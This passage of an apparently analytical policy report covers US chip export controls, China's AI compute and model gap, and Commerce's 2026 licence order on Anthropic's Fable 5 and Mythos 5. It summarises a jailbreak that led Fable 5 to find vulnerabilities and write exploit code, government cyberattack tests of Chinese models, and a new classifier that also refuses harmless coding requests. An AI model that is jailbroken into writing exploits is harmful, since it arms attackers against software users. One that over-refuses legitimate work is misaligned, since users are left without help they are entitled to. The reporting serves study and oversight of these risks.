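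One company's troubles can also push policy the other way. AFP's *Political fallout widens in Nvidia spy scandal* (2026) reports that in November 2026, as the scandal grew, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly criticised Commerce, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick agreed to testify to the Senate about export controls. Within days BIS released the remote-access rule, which it said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang as chief executive on 23 November. According to Orton's *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (2026), President Trump, citing the attorney general, said there was no evidence that Huang had broken the law. But he urged Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of export compliance.

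Defenders can fairly reply that elected leaders are supposed to weigh trade and foreign policy, and that ECRA directs them to. But BIS has to hear about its mistakes to learn from them. One of its technical advisory committees, which bring in outside experts, helped with the 2023 performance formula. Zheng writes that BIS has reportedly cut most of its work with these committees since 2025, and half of the companies that answered her question about outreach named the lack of meetings as a problem. Without that advice, BIS can still reverse controls quickly but is less likely to know which ones need changing.

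## Have the controls held back frontier AI in China?

Chinese developers have much less computing power than their American rivals, but their best models are only a few months behind. People who argue about whether the controls work often cite only one of these facts. Chinese developers can rent computing power abroad if they lack chips at home. They can also find ways to make good models with less computing power.

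### How many AI chips does China have?

Huawei is China's largest developer of AI chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, use estimates that it had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 of the 910B by the end of March 2026. They wrote for Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, which converts different chips into "H100-equivalents". One 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100, and one Nvidia B200 as about 2.5. The 910Cs therefore add up to:

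907,000 × 0.76 ≈ 690,000 H100s

Nvidia makes more powerful chips than Huawei, and more of them. Multiplying chip power by the number of chips, Somala and Bye (2026) calculate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei plans to put more computing power into each chip, connect far more chips into one system and improve its software, and in September 2026 it presented a faster timetable for those plans. Somala and Bye expect large improvements by 2030 but think Huawei is unlikely to catch up, because the export controls restrict its most important ways of growing.

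Manufacturing is one limit on China's supply of AI chips. The controls bar TSMC from making AI chips for Huawei, so Huawei depends on Chinese factories, chiefly those of SMIC. SMIC cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns, because the Dutch company that makes them has never had permission to ship one to China. SMIC instead prints the same layer in several passes on older machines, which takes longer and ruins more chips. Chinese factories may also be able to produce less than Huawei's past sales suggest, since at least one Huawei AI processor contained a die made by TSMC.

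Memory is another. Two South Korean companies and one American one make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and since December 2024 they have needed a licence to sell separate stacks of it to China. If Huawei runs short of memory, extra capacity at SMIC won't help it. (Cambricon and other Chinese companies also design AI chips, so Huawei's sales are a minimum for domestic output.)

Nvidia's legal sales to China are hard to add up because the company has sold several different chips there and BIS rarely releases licensing figures. Even the size of the latest batch is unclear. BIS had approved more than 879,000 AI chips by May 2026, but about 600,000 H200s were reportedly in storage in Hong Kong in November. The stored chips would give China almost as much computing power as all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March, if each is counted as one H100. Each would also be a large improvement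 on the chips China could get before. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the policy change could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

Smuggling may have supplied more than either. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Converting electricity use into a number of chips is rough, but if an H100 and its share of the server use about 1.4 kilowatts, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million H100s. Newer chips do more computing per kilowatt, so the total computing power could be nearly twice what that number of H100s would provide. The estimate comes from one firm's own data, and nobody can count smuggled chips directly.

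China's supply of AI chips was tightening by late 2026. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported in early November that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia B300s had jumped to $2.8 million, and that even the graphics cards China could buy legally were running short. On 23 November, BIS added the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List, according to *Recursive Self-Denial* (Rhodium Group, December 2026).

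### How much computing power can Chinese developers use?

A chip is useful only once someone has installed it in a data centre with enough electricity, cooling and networking. Cottier and Bye tried to measure how many chips were running at Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China:

1. They identified the cooling units in satellite images and estimated how much heat the units could remove. This gave them the power that the computers inside could draw, which was 286 megawatts for four buildings.
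2. They looked for signs of activity, such as water vapour above a cooling tower and the blur of moving fans. Three of the four buildings seemed to be operating.
3. They assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the mix of chips it was selling about four months earlier.

Cottier and Bye estimated that Horinger has about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about 14 times as much. That is more computing power than all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March. Cottier and Bye identified only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, which they expect to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

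Chinese companies made up part of the difference by renting computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, which relays a report in the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign capacity they could use remotely at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast dates from October, before BIS restricted such rentals. If the 2026 figure is right, Chinese developers could get more computing power from foreign data centres than from all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March. Much of the foreign capacity was probably also better for training, because those data centres could offer large clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

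Counting chips by location is a poor guide to who uses them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. But a server in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents does not count as Chinese, and one in Virginia may serve customers in Europe.

Rhodium Group makes a better comparison for this purpose, between the computing power installed in the United States and the total available to Chinese companies. It projects how many times larger the US figure would be under each of two policies.

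| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese companies rent US chips through large American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strictly enforce controls on rentals and smuggling, and withdraw H200 licences | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium Group thinks an outcome between the two scenarios is most likely. The largest uncertainty in its strict scenario by 2030 is how many chips China can make for itself.

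The controls do not account for the whole gap. Brookings, a Washington research institute, attributes the shortage at Chinese AI companies, especially start-ups, to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on it in 2025. Without the controls, Chinese companies would still have bought fewer chips than American ones. But the largest Chinese companies' huge orders for Nvidia's less powerful graphics cards suggest that they have money they can't spend on the chips they want.

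### How far behind are the models?

Models are easier to measure than chips because outsiders can test them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) scores open-weight models on a combined index of benchmarks and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached each score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had matched or exceeded that score 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

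The result depends partly on the date of measurement. The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it will keep growing until someone releases a better open model. Raschka also points out that American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true gap is larger.

The choice of index also matters. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model scored 55 on another index at release, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (58) and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (both 53).

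Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis by Barry for Epoch AI, found that the best one, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and estimated that it was four to seven months behind. The institute gave a range because the model lagged less on short tasks than on long ones.

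| Measure | When | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, average (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ability, average (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 months |

A gap of a few months can mean a substantial difference in ability. Epoch AI estimated an average gap of four months in early 2026, which is about the difference in ability between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

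All of these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, so they only indirectly compare China with the United States. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on Raschka's index, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese one. Amazon can buy as many chips as it can afford, so a lag of several months can arise without export controls.

### The test of Kimi K3

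AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, could carry out cyberattacks. They published the results on 23 July 2026, a week after K3's release. In one test, ExploitBench, the model must write working attacks on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. In another, it must complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports the results.

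| Test | Kimi K3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32 per cent | 24 per cent for the previous best open-weight model |
| Flaws that let the model run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | Average of 20 of 41 for the most capable closed models |
| Average progress through the network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 for the leading American models |
| Attempts that completed the network | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the strongest closed models |

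An average over many benchmarks can hide a large difference on the hardest tasks. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's index at its release, yet it never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which the best American models managed about half the time. CAISI similarly judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the best open-weight model at cyberattacks when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

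The comparison has some limits. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would not get the same results. Kimi K3's overall cyber score rested on a single benchmark, which leaves a wide margin of error. Tests of K3.1 Pro may be harder to interpret, because Moonshot deliberately reduced its ability to write exploits before releasing the weights (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

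A weaker model can still be dangerous. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and it got through the whole network once. In a separate test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

### Two readings of DeepSeek

The argument over whether Chinese models prove that the controls have failed began in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind the best closed models. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3. Renting H800 chips for the time DeepSeek reported for training V3 would cost $5.6 million at $2 per chip per hour, not counting earlier experiments or the purchase of the chips.

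Critics concluded that the controls had failed, because a company restricted to chips that Nvidia had weakened for China had come close to the leaders on a small budget. This suggested to them that better methods could replace better chips.

Supporters replied that the controls had hardly begun to work. The 2022 rule had let Nvidia sell the H800 freely in China. In their view, R1 showed that this rule was weak but gave little evidence of what a stricter one would do. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, had also said in a 2024 interview that the company had enough money and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips.

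The supporters were right about the H800. But if the controls were merely slow to take effect, the gap should have widened after BIS closed that loophole in October 2023. Instead, it has so far shrunk from 130 days for R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro, each measured when the weights came out. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against comparing models from different years on one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects what mattered when it was written. But their own assessment also suggests that the gap has narrowed. They think nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its business.

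### Why a small gap does not settle the matter

If computing power alone determined the quality of a model, a gap of a few months would be very surprising. Epoch AI finds that the AI computing power the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the computing power required for frontier models grew at the same rate, a country with a seventh as much would reach any given level about two years late, because 2.5^2.1 ≈ 7. The calculation is crude, since American computing power is divided among several rivals and much of it is used to serve customers, but it still leaves a large difference to explain between two years and a few months.

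The gap is small partly because Chinese developers could train on rented Nvidia chips abroad. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, August 2026) reports that Kimi K3 drew so much attention to this practice that a US agency began mapping the legal rentals. If a Chinese model is good because its developer used Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia, the small gap is evidence that the controls leaked, not that chips don't matter.

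Stockpiles also delay the controls' effect. A company can keep using its H800s for years, but its stock shrinks relative to what its rivals have. Suppose the stock equals 10% of the chips American companies install in one year. If those installations grow 2.5-fold a year, the same stock equals 4% of the next year's installations and 1.6% of those the year after.

Developers that are behind can also learn from the leaders through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This takes much less computing power than developing the same abilities independently. American companies and security agencies accuse Chinese developers of distilling on a large scale. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's abilities and credits the model's new architecture.

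The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) argues in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that K3.1 Pro refutes the accusation, because Moonshot improved its model after American companies had strengthened their defences. This is some evidence, but Moonshot may have collected useful answers earlier. According to Maier, K3.1 Pro also uses the same base model as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Building a new base model without American answers or rented American chips will be the harder test for Moonshot.

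More efficient methods help all developers, but they help followers in particular by quickly lowering the cost of matching what a leader has already shown is possible. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026). A developer content to stay a few months behind may therefore need much less computing power than one trying to lead.

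Chinese developers don't need enough chips to serve all their users. Once they publish a model's weights, other companies can run it on their own chips. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American computing infrastructure gives Chinese models a platform to spread. Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day by August 2026. A chip shortage at home could limit a Chinese company's revenue without limiting how widely people use its model.

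Chinese developers expect chip shortages to slow them down. In November 2026, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* in The Business Times cited unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all its overseas Nvidia chips. A company may have reason to emphasise its difficulties to get looser rules, or to play them down to reassure investors. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a forecast that Chinese models may trail their competitors by up to nine months.

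People also disagree about how much a lead of several months matters. Rhodium Group traces the disagreement to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their own successors. Anthropic wants tighter controls because it thinks the United States has limited time to lock in its lead. If models can soon improve themselves without human help, whoever builds them first might gain a permanent lead, and a six-month delay could matter enormously. Jensen Huang regards recursive self-improvement as another step in ordinary AI development. He thinks the United States is giving up sales and influence for a lead that Chinese companies can close.

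### Did the controls build up Huawei and China's open models?

Huang and others argue that the controls do the United States more lasting harm by forcing China to become self-reliant. Chinese companies that would have bought Nvidia's chips have had to buy Huawei's. Each large customer helps fund Huawei's next chip, and the customer's engineers find faults in Huawei's software. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that by November 2026 The New York Times was describing Huawei as central to China's AI effort.

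Jin and colleagues argue that a company that fears losing access to foreign technology has good reason to prefer an open model, which it can download, change and run on whatever chips it has. They counted how often developers "forked", or made a copy to work on, software projects connected with language models on GitHub. Around major US policy events, forks rose by 0.143 per project per week for projects associated with China, compared with 0.012 for American ones. The difference was largest around the export controls that directly limited access to advanced chips. After 2022, Chinese researchers also paid more attention to methods that save computing power.

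Jin and colleagues describe this as an association. It is modest, at 0.143 extra copies per project a week, or about one every seven weeks. Open models were also improving quickly in the same years, which would have attracted Chinese developers anyway.

The main reply is that Beijing wanted self-reliance long before the United States restricted AI chips. Jin and colleagues themselves find that China's 13th Five-Year Plan, which began in 2016, included technological self-reliance among its national priorities. They trace official support for open, collaborative innovation to a 2015 strategy. Even when the United States finally offered a good chip, the H200, Chinese officials limited imports and steered companies towards domestic processors.

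That evidence is less decisive than it looks, because the earlier controls may have helped cause Chinese officials' reluctance to buy. By 2026 they had watched the United States ban the H20 and allow it again within about three months, and could reasonably have concluded that American supply was unreliable. The controls may also have mattered more to Chinese companies than to the government. ByteDance and Tencent still wanted Nvidia's chips, so Beijing's policy alone might not have made them such large customers of Huawei.

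If the critics are entirely right, Chinese chip production grows quickly under strict controls and would grow slowly under loose ones. On Rhodium Group's projections, American computing power in 2030 would then be five times China's under either policy. Strict controls would still have produced a larger gap in 2027, but the United States would have lost the chip sales. If Chinese production grows at the same rate under both policies, whether fast or slow, strict controls leave China further behind in 2030. Faster Chinese production could therefore cancel the benefit of the controls by 2030, but only if the controls sped it up a great deal. The critics' case might improve after 2030, because Huawei would keep the factories and customers it had gained.

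The timing of orders for Huawei's chips could help show how strong the backlash is. If American controls drive demand, orders should have jumped after October 2023 and April 2025 and weakened after the United States let H20 sales resume in July 2025. If Beijing's plans drive it, orders should follow Chinese subsidies and instructions regardless of US policy. Researchers could also look at Chinese industries where Beijing sought self-reliance and the United States imposed no controls. Similar progress there would suggest the controls made little difference.

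The new limits on renting abroad will test whether a lack of chips holds Chinese models back. If Moonshot's forecast is right, the time between its major models should lengthen after the grace period for existing rental contracts ends in February 2027. But American companies have tightened their defences against distillation in the same months, so either change could cause a slowdown. The most useful comparison would be between Chinese developers that trained on rented Nvidia chips and those that already used Huawei's at home, because both groups face the stronger defences but only the first is losing its chips.

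## Do export controls restrain American frontier developers?

The chip controls hardly restrict what American developers may build at home, because developers need no licence to buy chips for an American data centre. BIS also does not limit the size of their training runs, require them to test a model for safety before releasing it, or ask them to report what they are training.

Some of the rules even favour American buyers. The conditions on H200 sales to China, for example, give American customers priority. The controls also stop rich Chinese companies from bidding for Nvidia's best chips.

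BIS has more influence over where a developer builds. An American company that files reports can take advanced chips to Malaysia without a licence, but it needs one for Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. The AI Diffusion Rule would also have limited how much computing power an approved American company could place abroad and set security conditions to protect the weights it stored there from theft. Neither term would have limited how capable a model could be.

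A rule that limited training itself would need tools that the export controls lack. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, call the infrastructure behind dangerous training runs "largely unregulated" and design a "pause button" for it. They propose a limit on the number of operations in a training run, chips that stop or need a new licence at that limit, a registry of who holds the chips, and audits of the chips' activity records. One of the group works for PauseAI, which campaigns for such a pause, but a government with milder aims would need many of the same tools.

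The export rules do not require data centres in the United States to use any of those tools, and some of the tools do not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites estimates that tamper-resistant meters on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Cloud companies' billing records are available now, and researchers have identified AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy when nobody was trying to hide it.

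### The reporting duty of 2023

The United States briefly required developers to report large training runs. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, how they protected its weights and how it performed in safety tests. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the President powers over industry for national defence. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) would have been a poor basis for the order, because training a model in the United States does not involve an export.

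Biden's order also covered large computing clusters. As Ansari describes it, a cluster counted if it could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second and had networking faster than 100 gigabits a second. At the H100's 16-bit speed, that is:

10²⁰ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 101,000 H100s

Under the order, officials would have known which companies were training the largest models. But the order did not stop anyone from training or releasing a model, and the government had no independent way to check the figures companies reported. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and BIS added no similar reporting requirement to the export rules.

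On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary arrangement instead. Developers could give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who could use it early. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing of AI models. Ten days later, Commerce imposed a licence requirement on two AI models.

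### The letter to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. It offered Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that use it to find and fix software weaknesses. Three days later Anthropic switched both off for every customer.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Its main sentence, quoted in the Bloomberg report *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* in News Times, required the company to get a licence before exporting, reexporting or transferring the models to "any destination worldwide", or releasing them to any "foreign person" anywhere. That term covers people who are neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents, so the order applied to some Anthropic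 employees and to foreign customers living in the United States. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans, because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The firm warned clients that blocking foreign employees' logins might not be enough, because a company's software could also send their requests to the models automatically.

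Commerce withdrew the requirement in two steps.

| From | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Selected security partners | The public |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Organisations on an approved list, with their foreign staff; Anthropic's foreign staff | No customers |
| 1 July | Anthropic's partners, without a licence | The public |

In the second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and that he could change the approved list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious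 activity. He reserved the right to restore the requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, but he set no criteria for doing so and promised no hearing or appeal.

### Why did Commerce act?

Lutnick gave no reason in the first letter. The reported cause was a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model to ignore its safeguards, which Amazon researchers had found in Fable 5. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter with officials.

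*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the administration's account, as given by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused. He compared what the jailbreak allowed to a working "cyber weapon" and described the export control as a last resort. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

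Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor, previously known flaws. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Three of them, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could write it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest.

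If those tests were sound, withdrawing Fable 5 kept very little from attackers, who could get the same help elsewhere. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter calling for the controls to end. But the tests covered only what Amazon's researchers had found, so officials could reasonably worry that someone would extend the method to the stronger abilities that Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5. Anthropic itself expects people to eventually find jailbreaks that unlock a wide range of abilities, though nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June.

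Before the release on 1 July, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects forbidden requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often. Blocked requests go to an older model. Anthropic also promised the government early access to important new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

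According to Anthropic, the government's AI testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that about the old safeguards, it is unclear why the model had to be withdrawn. Perhaps CAISI reached its view only after 12 June, or perhaps officials objected less to the safeguards than to Anthropic's refusal to withdraw the model. Lutnick's public explanation was vague. He wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

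Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July, saying it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role. He also said that no other departments had formally reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but in his view an is-informed letter does not need their approval.

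### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code concerns interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. Both apply only to exports, reexports and transfers, so Commerce first had to show that letting someone use a model over the internet counted as one of these.

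Rozenshtein considers three things that Commerce might have been trying to control.

| What Commerce controls | Whom the control reaches | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign staff who handle them, and anyone who receives a copy | Customers never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers, such as attack code | Foreign users who obtain them | Lutnick named the models, not any kind of answer |
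| All use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS has long treated remote computing as a service |

Weights fit the regulations best because they are technology that someone can copy and send. If Anthropic put them on a server in Canada, it would be exporting them in the ordinary sense. But a control on weights alone would have let customers keep using Fable 5 while denying some of the employees who could fix the model access to its weights.

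There is also a fair case for controlling some of a model's answers. ECRA defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items. If a model writes an attack tool of a kind that the EAR restrict and sends it to someone in another country, the company has sent that tool across a border. Lutnick's letter went much further, because it also covered ordinary requests, such as a French customer asking for help with a recipe.

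To justify that, Commerce would have to treat all foreign use as an export. That would contradict BIS's advisory opinions on cloud services, which were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

The rules for foreigners inside the United States pose a further problem for Commerce, because a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights, design or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

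Commerce could argue that a determined user can obtain the technology by distillation, which means training a copy of the model on its answers. The Harvard essay compares this to reverse-engineering ordinary software. An engineer can recover something like the source code from a finished program, but the EAR still exclude finished programs from the deemed export rule. The analogy is good but imperfect, because BIS wrote that exclusion before anyone could copy so much of a product's value through its answers.

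BIS has not consistently applied the June letter's theory that remote use is an export. In the AI Diffusion Rule it controlled weights but left foreign customers free to use the models. In November 2026, when it wanted to restrict Chinese companies' use of rented chips, it required a licence to supply the chips but not to rent them out. BIS described this as aligning protections for remote access with existing controls on shipments. If remote use were an export, BIS could have controlled the rentals directly, including those from data centres in Texas. Its more careful wording in November suggests that it either doubted the June theory or preferred not to test it in court.

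### Did Commerce have to consult anyone first?

Section 4817 requires the President to identify emerging technologies through an interagency process that considers foreign progress, the effect on American research and whether a control would work. The process must include a public comment period. Commerce then controls the technologies identified, and it may use interim measures such as telling a person that they need a licence.

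That last part helps Commerce, since it describes almost exactly what Lutnick did. But the power covers technologies that the government has already identified. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) and dated 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the identification procedure before singling out Anthropic's models, and if not, what allowed it to skip that step. Kessler later testified that is-informed letters in general need no formal interagency approval, but this does not explain how Commerce could use section 4817 for a technology that had not gone through the section's own process.

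A defender of the letter could say that an interim control would be useless if it had to wait for months of comments. Commerce also had a second ground in section 744.22, which concerns the risk of an item reaching particular users and does not require BIS to identify an emerging technology before it acts.

That ground had its own weakness, because section 744.22 covers military intelligence in a limited set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The risk of Chinese intelligence using Fable 5 does not obviously justify requiring a licence for a civilian in Norway. Mayer Brown accepts that public evidence of the models' hacking abilities supported some concern about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on this basis "without precedent". Commerce's best reply would be that Anthropic could not reliably tell who was using the model, and that an intelligence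 officer could easily pretend to be in Norway.

### The lawsuit that ended too soon

Anthropic complied with the letter and did not sue, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. The American company filed its complaint in Washington, D.C., on 23 June and asked the judge to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion had employees in Canada and had built its product around Fable 5. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion dropped the case after the controls ended, as its lawyers noted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, and no court ruled on the letter.

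Legion would probably have struggled to show the clear breach of ECRA that *Changji* requires. Showing that the government's reading of "export" was doubtful would not have been enough. Cremean (2026), writing before the letter, expected courts to uphold agencies' decisions on exports.

Two arguments come closer to meeting that test. One is that section 4817 requires public comment before the government identifies a technology, though Commerce could answer that the section does not expressly forbid a letter in the meantime. The other relies on IEEPA's exception for "informational materials", which Legion also raised. ECRA incorporates that limit, so a court might find the prohibition it needs there, although the Harvard essay treats the limit as one that the EAR lack. Legion would still have had to show that a model, or an answer not yet generated, counts as informational material. The exception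 fits existing books and films more easily than text generated on request.

### Free speech and retaliation

Critics also object on constitutional grounds. EFF, a digital rights group, fought export controls on encryption software in the 1990s and helped establish in court that "code is speech". It says restrictions on AI models raise the same concerns because people need such tools to express themselves. ECRA's exemption from ordinary review would not by itself keep a constitutional claim out of court.

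The encryption cases are only partly helpful because they involved programmers who wanted to publish code for others to read, while Anthropic keeps its code and weights secret and sells the use of its models. A court might regard the weights as part of a machine and the ban as a restriction on a commercial service, but still accept that the model's answers are speech and that customers have some right to receive them. The government might also argue that it was regulating what the model could do, regardless of the ideas it expressed.

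Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, draws the opposite lesson from the old limits on encryption exports. He cited them as a reason to think the government may use export controls to keep AI companies in line, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026).

A court could rule on a retaliation claim without deciding whether a model is speech. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk" in February 2026. A court temporarily blocked the designation. EFF sees the export control as another attack on the company and notes that the government did not restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. After the June letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

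The evidence is mixed on whether Commerce was acting on a security concern or trying to ruin Anthropic. Commerce had a specific report from a third party with a financial interest in Anthropic's success, and it lifted the controls within 18 days, after Anthropic changed the safeguards. That looks more like a security dispute. The best evidence for the other explanation is unequal treatment. Commerce has not publicly explained why it pulled only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 if eight models could write the same exploit.

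### What the letter stopped

The letter stopped a company from selling its best product for 18 days. No chip control has done that to an American developer. Woodward and Rogoyski stress the effect abroad, where businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to the models without warning or contractual remedy. Some were using the models to defend their networks. The European Commission warned that such controls should not discriminate.

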